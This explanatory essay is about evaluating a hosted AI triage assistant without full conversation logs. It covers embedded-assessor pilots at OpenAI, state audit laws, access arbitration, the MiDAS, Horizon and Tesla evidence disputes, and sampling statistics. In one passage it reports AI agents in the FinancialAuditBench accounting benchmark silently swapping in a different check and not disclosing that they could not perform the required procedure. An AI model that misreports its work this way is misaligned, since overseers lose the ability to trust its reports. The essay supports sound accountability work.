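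Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce's staff have six weeks on site from early December, and OpenAI does not pay them. They can read raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the unredacted report. Transluce says its access is not comparable to employee-level access.

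Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, involving six people over four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the project's publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, which helps readers tell a clean result from an incomplete one.

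Apollo has complained that OpenAI narrowed the pilot and that this might prevent a definite answer to Apollo's main questions, as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December. Safety researchers had earlier said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to admit them, but agrees that the pilot doesn't meet chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

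The more basic problem for the hospital is that OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on training and internal use, not customers' use. The materials it offers assessors include source code, training data and monitoring systems, but the list doesn't mention customers' conversations. Some consumer chats may be in the training data, but the triage assistant's conversations shouldn't be, because OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default. At Anthropic, even an employee's access would not normally include conversations with its most capable models.

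That restriction protects patients, and working in the building shouldn't be enough to let six visitors read medical messages. But it means an embedded assessor could approve the model without seeing any triage conversations.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Embedded assessors also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. On 9 October, a month before announcing its assessors, OpenAI disclosed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called their conduct a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

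The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, but said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible. A company can have a legitimate rule about confidential information, and enforcing it can still frighten people whose job is to talk to evaluators. OpenAI's new rules on employee discussions may help if they specify exactly what staff can share. They may also make conversations more guarded, since the company has to confirm a remark before Apollo can rely on it in public.

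### New American audit laws

State legislators have begun to regulate outside evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues list the laws passed in 2026, and none of the provisions they describe gives an auditor a right to deployment logs.

| Law | What it does | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Lets the state officially designate independent verification organisations, by 2028 | Nobody; AI companies needn't hire one |
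| California AB 1405 | Creates a public register of AI auditors, by 2029 | Auditors |
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires a yearly independent audit of catastrophic risks, from 2028 | Large developers of the most advanced models |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Starts a pilot with up to five approved organisations | Nobody; companies can volunteer |

Only Illinois requires an audit. An auditor there has some leverage to get logs, because it could ask for them as evidence and might refuse to sign without them. But the audit covers catastrophic risks such as large-scale attacks, so it would not cover a triage assistant that underrates the severity of asthma. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress, would require audits twice a year, also for catastrophic risks.

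Connecticut's pilot is closer to what a hospital needs because it assesses whole AI systems against standards set by the state. A company that passes can use the result as "evidentiary support" if it is sued. This gives companies a reason to cooperate, and a careful evaluator could require access to logs before approving a system. If the evaluator didn't require that access, a company sued by an injured patient might defend itself with an official-looking certificate from someone who had never read the conversations.

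### An arbiter for disputes over access

In November 2026 Kalkar and colleagues proposed taking the decision about access away from the company. Under their plan:

1. The evaluator writes down the question, the system version, the people affected, the methods and the evidence needed before testing begins.
2. A public or independent oversight body checks that the request is proportionate and that the evaluator can keep the material secure.
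3. A company that objects has to propose an alternative.
4. If the two can't agree, an arbiter makes a final and legally binding decision.
5. The evaluator reports what it could not assess, and "insufficient evidence" counts as a valid result.

The procedure borrows from Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, including the requirement that a request be necessary and proportionate. The fifth step is the cleverest because it would give companies a reason not to withhold records. At present, a company can withhold them and still quote the favourable parts of an evaluation. Under the fifth step, missing evidence would lead to a published finding of its own.

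The proposal also covers deployed systems, where several organizations each hold part of the evidence. For the triage assistant, the evaluator could request version records from the model provider, and operating logs, complaints and staff interviews from the companies and hospitals that use the model. Each organization would receive the findings about its own part, but not the others' secrets. The oversight body would get the full report, and the public would get a statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits. The company could respond and correct faults, but unresolved disputes would stay on the record.

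The plan needs institutions that barely exist, as Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge. It also needs a law making evaluation compulsory for systems like this one, because an arbiter can't rule on a request that the company was free to ignore. Arbitration takes time, so the company would have to suspend routine deletion from the evaluator's first request until the arbiter ruled.

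## Judging an evaluation made without the logs

Until there is an arbiter like the one Kalkar and colleagues propose, evaluators will often have to work without some of the records, and hospitals and patients will have to decide how far to trust the results. Disputes over older software in Michigan, Britain and Florida show how missing records change what people conclude. None of these disputes involved a language model, so they apply only partly to hosted AI.

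### Michigan's fraud accusations

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. MiDAS compared claimants' records with employers' filings and federal databases, and sent people an online questionnaire when something didn't match, according to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026). In two years the agency charged more than 40,000 people with misrepresentation and demanded about five times what it had paid them, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026).

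The state's Auditor General later reviewed over 22,000 of the fraud determinations and found that 93% of those, about 20,500, involved no fraud. The rate among all the determinations could be higher or lower, because the reviewed cases may have differed from the rest.

The people accused wanted to know why. FOX 17 (2016) reported that the auditor had told the agency that year to explain its accusations better, and Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* noted that the agency had not released details of the algorithm. The auditor also had trouble getting the data, because the agency had to request it from its outside developer. A class action ended only in 2024, with $20 million for about 3,000 claimants. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), which rates lawsuits by how much evidence the claimants obtained, lists full access in that case but only partial access in a separate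 suit against the system's vendors.

The vendor maintained that the system did what the state intended. In *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023), its reply to a later audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency objected that lawmakers of both parties had urged it to rush money out during the pandemic. The agency also expected a replacement system to give it easier access to its own data.

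The auditor could measure the error rate without understanding the algorithm, because a reviewer could reopen a claimant's file and check whether there had been any fraud. A hospital can measure the triage assistant's error rate in the same way if it keeps the assistant's answers alongside its patients' outcomes. Explaining the errors is harder with a hosted model, because one more company holds some of the information needed to explain them. Michigan may soon face this difficulty, since its software for reading food-aid cases now uses Google's Vertex AI. The ACLU of Michigan's *AI SNAP Benefits FOIA* (2026) requests records because the extent of the AI's role "remains murky".

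*Into the Unknown* (2026) describes a local government agency that wanted to audit whether its online advertisements reached some groups more than others. The agency could get data from its vendor only through one-off support requests, which blocked the audit. It has since specified the data it will require from future vendors.

### The Post Office's Horizon accounts

The UK Post Office took legal action against subpostmasters, the people who run its branches, over money that appeared to be missing from their accounts. The accounts came from Horizon, a computer system with bugs that Fujitsu ran. *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law* (2022) explains that the courts presumed computer evidence reliable unless there was evidence to the contrary. Fujitsu held much of the evidence that might have rebutted this presumption.

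Fujitsu's 1999 contract required an audit trail of "all Transactions and Events" that nobody could alter or delete, according to *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited* (Patterson, 2023), written for the public inquiry into the scandal. But access to the records was limited. The Post Office had to submit an Audit Record Query, and under Fujitsu's *Network Banking Management of Prosecution Support* (2005) each form could cover only one branch. Fujitsu normally extracted ten fields, such as the user, time, product and value, though the Post Office could ask for others. Charges depended on the number of queries, according to a witness statement published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024). By June 2008 a Post Office security official was looking for the original terms because requests were "far higher than the original agreement", according to an email released by the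 Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025).

Lee Castleton, who ran the Marine Drive branch, is one example. In autumn 2005 the Post Office asked Fujitsu for his branch's transactions and events from the first three months of 2004. In one of its two requests, it also asked for an analysis of helpdesk calls that might point to faults. Fujitsu sent the records on CD within weeks, and Castleton received a spreadsheet of transaction data when the Post Office sued him. Years later the inquiry asked for the raw records behind that spreadsheet's entries for 2 February 2004. Fujitsu's archive now goes back only to about June 2007. The company found one old CD from the branch, but its records started on 12 March and so did not cover that day.

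Even a complete extract might not have helped him. The ten fields contain Horizon's record of what a clerk did, and a bug could make that record wrong. When the inquiry asked whether a subpostmaster could have used the extracts to tell if Horizon was working properly, Fujitsu replied that it "cannot confirm" they were sufficient on their own.

The audit trail also had gaps. In August 2000, backup tapes failed at both data centres and a courier then lost one of them, though Fujitsu recovered most of the six days of data from other sources. Later extracts contained duplicates or left out data through operator error. Fujitsu has identified about 2,400 queries since November 2002 and says it could not forensically check the answers to all of them.

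In its *Phase 4 Written Closing Submissions* (2024), Fujitsu apologised for its role in "appalling miscarriages of justice" and expressed regret for supporting the prosecutions. The submissions address failings in Fujitsu's audit data and in the Post Office's disclosure.

A hospital using a hosted model has weaker rights to the logs than the Post Office had. From 2004 Fujitsu kept audit data for seven years and had to answer queries, whereas a model provider typically keeps a conversation for 30 days and doesn't have to hand over its copy. But the hospital can judge the result more easily. A subpostmaster could often check whether money was really missing only through Horizon, while a doctor can examine the man with asthma and see that he needed immediate help.

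Horizon also shows that a log's name can mislead. Fujitsu's *Audit Record Query (ARQ) Request Form* (2024) states that the "Interface Interaction" logs do not contain keystrokes, which the system doesn't capture, and strongly warns about relying on these logs. A hospital that receives a file called a "full conversation log" should check what it contains.

### The crash data Tesla said it didn't have

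In 2019 a Tesla Model S using the Autopilot driver-assistance system ran off a road in the Florida Keys and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had looked away after dropping his phone. A lawsuit over the crash, filed in 2021, reached a jury in 2025. Fortune (2025) describes this as rare because courts often dismiss such cases or the company settles them.

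The plaintiffs asked Tesla for the "collision snapshot", data that included what the car's cameras had detected. The cameras had detected Benavides, according to The Spokesman-Review. Tesla told the plaintiffs that the snapshot didn't exist, Electrek (2025) reports. So their lawyers took a forensic copy of the car's Autopilot computer to a hacker known as greentheonly, who found the key data within minutes, according to the Washington Post account quoted by FlowingData (2025).

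The car sent the snapshot to Tesla's server about three minutes after the crash, received an acknowledgement and then "unlinked" its own copy. Unlinking removes a file's entry from the index but leaves the contents in place until something overwrites them. The plaintiffs' expert, Alan Moore, told the jury that Tesla had therefore had the data all along. *Plaintiffs' Expert Says Tesla Deleted Data From Crashed Car* (Bolado, 2025) reported his testimony as an accusation that Tesla deleted the data. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* notes that uploading the data and then marking the local copy for deletion was standard practice at the time. That may explain why the file was missing from the car, but it doesn't explain why Tesla failed to find the copy on its server.

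The crash data showed that the car had detected that it was leaving the drivable area but did not alert the driver or brake, according to Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026). An evaluator with only the wreck and the driver's statement might have concluded that the car had failed to detect the end of the road, which is a different fault with a different remedy.

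The jury found Tesla partly to blame, and the ruling came to $243 million. The American Bazaar reports that Tesla holds the driver, who was pressing the accelerator, solely responsible and asked the court to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

This case is the least comparable, because the plaintiffs had the car. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the car-safety researcher Philip Koopman describes a memory card behind the dashboard that can hold data going back to the day of purchase. A hospital using a hosted model has no such card. If the provider says it has no record of a request, the hospital can only check that answer against its own copy of the record or the vendor's. An evaluator should therefore report "the provider told us it had no record" rather than "there was no record".

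### Substitutes for the logs

Evaluators who can't get the logs use other evidence, and each kind tends to err in its own way.

| Substitute | What it can show | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box tests | That a fault exists and which details trigger it | The tester chooses the cases |
| Simulated users | Faults that develop over a long conversation | Simulated people are clearer and calmer than real ones |
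| Volunteers' conversations | How some people really write, and what happened to them | People with a bad experience are more likely to take part |
| Complaints | That particular failures happened | Most failures lead to no complaint |
| A sample the provider chose | Real use, including rare situations | The provider's choice, deliberate or not |

Black-box tests are strongest when rules determine the right answer. For example, Nel Escher's method, summarised by the Digital Government Hub, checks websites that tell people whether they qualify for benefits. The tester invents households, enters them into the website automatically, translates the eligibility rules into code and looks for cases where the website and the code give different results. Triage has no such rules, so clinicians have to judge the answers.

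In a test with simulated users, an AI model plays the patient and answers the assistant's questions. This could reveal that the assistant stops accounting for the inhaler after six messages, which a one-message test would miss. But the model playing the patient follows a script, so it is unlikely to mistype symptoms or give up halfway, as a patient who can't breathe might, unless someone instructed it to. If it is related to the model under test, it may also phrase things in the way the assistant handles best.

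Volunteers' conversations avoid this problem but distort the rates. In the earlier example, 0.26% of triage conversations contained dangerous advice. If people who received such advice were five times as likely as others to share their conversations, it would appear in about 1.3% of the shared ones.

Complaints err in the other direction, and a low number can even be a sign of good administration. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compared public records of AI failures with measures of how capable and digitised governments are, and found that failures were less visible where governments were more capable. The paper attributes this to competent administrations absorbing problems internally. This is only a correlation, but an efficient complaints desk at a hospital could easily make failures less visible in the same way.

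Incident reports have further faults. Lin and colleagues note that the US register of automated-driving crashes can contain unverified information and several reports of one crash, and that companies differ in how much they can learn about their own crashes. California's reports on how often test drivers had to take over are also hard to compare, because each company chose its own routes and conditions, and one that tested only on quiet roads would look safer.

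Records supplied by the company under review cannot independently confirm its claims, though they are the most tempting substitute for the logs because they come from real use. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on accounting audits, found agents mistakenly relying on such records. To confirm money a client said it had received, they checked the client's own list of receipts instead of a bank statement. The entries matched, but this showed only that the client's claims were consistent with its own records.

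*Applied and Filtered* (2026) is an independent audit of a public employment agency's recruitment system, based on records of five years of actual decisions. Those records made it possible to follow differences between groups through each stage of the process and over time. None of the substitutes in the table would allow this, because none covers everyone who passed through the system.

### What a complaint count or a random sample can prove

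All the numbers here are invented. The hospital group has had 200,000 triage conversations and 60 complaints of dangerous advice. If every complaint is valid and each concerns a different conversation, the failure rate is at least:

60 ÷ 200,000 = 0.03%

This is a minimum, because nobody knows how many patients received dangerous advice and didn't complain. If the true number who received it were 520, as in the earlier example, about one in nine would have complained. If some complaints were mistaken, the minimum would be lower.

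A random sample can provide a ceiling. Suppose clinicians read 3,000 conversations, chosen at random, and find no dangerous answer. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of that result is:

(1 − *p*)^3,000

If the failure rate were 0.1%, a random sample of 3,000 conversations would have about a 5% chance of containing no failures. An evaluator who finds none in such a sample can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above roughly 0.1%, which is 200 conversations in 200,000. For any sample with no failures, dividing 3 by the sample size gives the approximate upper limit.

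If the clinicians find six dangerous answers instead, the best estimate is 0.2%, or 400 conversations, but because of chance the 95% range is roughly 150 to 870. Readers given only the estimate of 400 would not know that the real number could be twice as high.

Reading 3,000 conversations at five minutes each takes 250 hours. To lower the ceiling to 0.03%, the clinicians would have to read 10,000 conversations and find no dangerous answers, which would take over 800 hours.

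The ceiling is also for patients as a whole, and the failure rate could be higher in a smaller group. If 2% of patients have asthma, the sample contains about 60 asthma conversations. Even if the evaluator finds nothing wrong in those 60, the failure rate for asthma patients could still be 5%. An evaluator worried about asthma should draw a separate random sample of asthma conversations.

### Why the arithmetic fails if the provider picks the sample

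These calculations all assume that every conversation was equally likely to be selected. Suppose 520 of the 200,000 conversations were dangerous, but the provider removes those its own software marked as problematic before handing anything over. If the software correctly marked 468 dangerous conversations and wrongly marked 1,995 safe ones, 52 dangerous conversations remain among 197,537.

An evaluator who draws 3,000 conversations at random from what is left has a 45% chance of finding no cases, and would then report a ceiling of 0.1% when the true rate is 0.26%. A larger sample makes this worse, because the estimate would look far more precise and still be wrong by a factor of about ten. With 30,000 conversations, the evaluator would probably find about eight cases and estimate a rate of 0.03%, with a range from 0.01% to 0.05%.

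Even when the provider is honest, restrictions that sound reasonable can remove the conversations most likely to be dangerous. The provider's lawyers may have withheld every conversation that is the subject of a complaint, or the hospital may restrict the records of patients in intensive care.

The evaluator can avoid most of the problem by controlling the draw:

1. The vendor lists a code for every conversation in the period, and the hospital checks the total against its own count.
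2. The evaluator picks 3,000 codes with a random-number generator that the vendor doesn't control.
3. The vendor delivers those conversations without substituting others.
4. The evaluator counts how many never arrived and includes them in the result.

The fourth step can matter more than the sample size. If 150 of the 3,000 are missing and the other 2,850 contain six dangerous answers, the rate in the sample is 0.2% if all the missing ones were safe and 5.2% if all were dangerous. The true rate is probably much nearer 0.2%, but the evaluator can't establish that from the sample. If a company fills the gaps with replacements, as the newspapers allege OpenAI did, the sample looks complete and nobody calculates the higher figure.

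### How to read an evaluation report

The triage vendor might write in its brochure, "Independent experts reviewed 3,000 conversations and found no dangerous advice." A buyer should ask for the full report and check five things.

1. **Version.** The report should name the model snapshot, the vendor's prompt and the host, with dates. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that a finding apply only to the version, uses and conditions it specifies, and that the report list whatever the evaluator left out.
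2. **Population.** The buyer needs to know whose conversations they were. Results from a daytime clinic with mostly native speakers may not hold for a city emergency department at night. The report should also make clear whether the evaluator tested the staff or only the software.
3. **Sampling.** The report should state who drew the sample, from what list, and who decided what counted as dangerous. If it doesn't, the buyer should treat the 3,000 conversations as examples and ignore any percentage based on them.
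4. **Missing records.** There should be a number for the records the evaluator requested and didn't get, with the reasons.
5. **Right to publish.** The report should state who could change or block it. Even assessors embedded at AI companies have to accept some redactions, so the useful question is whether the report marks where they are.

Evaluators often claim, without testing it, that staff will correct a system's errors. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examined audits of software that interprets mixed DNA samples for criminal trials. In some audits, the auditors saw the software fail and claimed that a trained analyst would notice and correct the error, although no experiment had tested whether analysts do. A triage vendor makes the same kind of claim if it argues that nurses will override bad advice, which the hospital can test by counting overrides.

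The right to publish also affects the statistics. If 0.1% of a system's answers are dangerous, a sample of 3,000 has a 5% chance of containing none. A vendor that commissioned five such reviews and could suppress four of them would have a 23% chance of getting at least one clean result to publish.

A report can pass all five checks and still be wrong. Clinicians can misjudge an answer, and *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (Albiston, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes "symbolic compliance", in which a company's practices don't match its audit reports. But a buyer without technical training can apply the checks in an hour, and the brochure's sentence fails all of them.

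### When the finding should be "insufficient evidence"

Evaluators dislike reporting that they couldn't reach a conclusion, and AI agents can also fail to report this. In *FinancialAuditBench*, when a procedure called for transactions from after the end of the financial year and the file contained none, some agents checked transactions from within the year instead and didn't note that they couldn't do what the procedure required. A human evaluator who was refused the conversations and tested the model on its own instead, without saying so, would be making much the same mistake.

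A workable rule is to set the acceptable failure rate beforehand, then check whether the evidence shows that the system is above or below it. Suppose the hospital group will accept dangerous advice in at most 0.3% of conversations. If a proper random sample of 3,000 conversations contains no failures, the system passes, because the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1%. With six failures, the range is about 0.07% to 0.44%, which includes 0.3%, so the evaluator should report insufficient evidence and read more conversations. If 150 records are missing, reading more won't help until the vendor produces or explains them.

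The rule isn't symmetrical, because complaints can show that the assistant fails but not that it passes, however few there are. If 700 complaints were valid, the rate would be at least 0.35% and the assistant would fail, even if nobody had seen a log. Similarly, a tester who repeatedly gets the assistant to tell a man with severe asthma to wait has proved that the fault exists, and shouldn't call the evidence insufficient only because the frequency is unknown.

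People may treat an inconclusive finding as permission to keep using the assistant, so the hospital should decide in advance how it will respond to one. For an emergency department, a cautious choice would be to let the assistant raise a patient's urgency but not lower it until the hospital has the evidence.

### When missing records should count against the holder

With Horizon, the courts' presumption put the burden on subpostmasters, who didn't hold the records. In an Argentine case, the lack of records counted against the system's operator instead. Buenos Aires had connected its street cameras to a face-recognition system for finding fugitives, without proper oversight, logging or records of accuracy. The system was frozen in 2020, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that it was declared unconstitutional in 2022, a decision upheld on appeal pending better safeguards. Europe's new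 product liability rules similarly let a court presume a defect if a company withholds evidence.

An evaluator lacks a court's powers but can still choose how to treat a missing record. The evaluator should assume that the record would not have helped its holder if the holder had it, or had a duty to keep it, when somebody asked, and refused an arrangement that would have protected patients and trade secrets. In the example with 150 missing conversations, the evaluator would present the 5.2% figure first, and the vendor could bring it down by handing over the conversations.

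Other gaps in the logs should widen the range of the estimate, but they aren't grounds for blame. The courier who lost Fujitsu's tape wasn't hiding anything, and a provider with zero data retention can't hand over a conversation it promised not to keep. Punishing that provider would push companies to store more patient messages than they need. A vendor that chose zero retention and then kept no log of its own is harder to excuse, because it knew no other copy would exist.

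The inference from a missing record should also stay close to what that record would have shown. If the model provider refuses to release the hidden reasoning, the evaluator can decline to accept its explanation of why the assistant underrated an asthma attack. The refusal isn't evidence of how often the assistant makes that mistake, which the evaluator can count from the answers. The same applies to the hospital. If it could have recorded its nurses' overrides and didn't, it can't defend the assistant by claiming that the nurses caught the mistakes.
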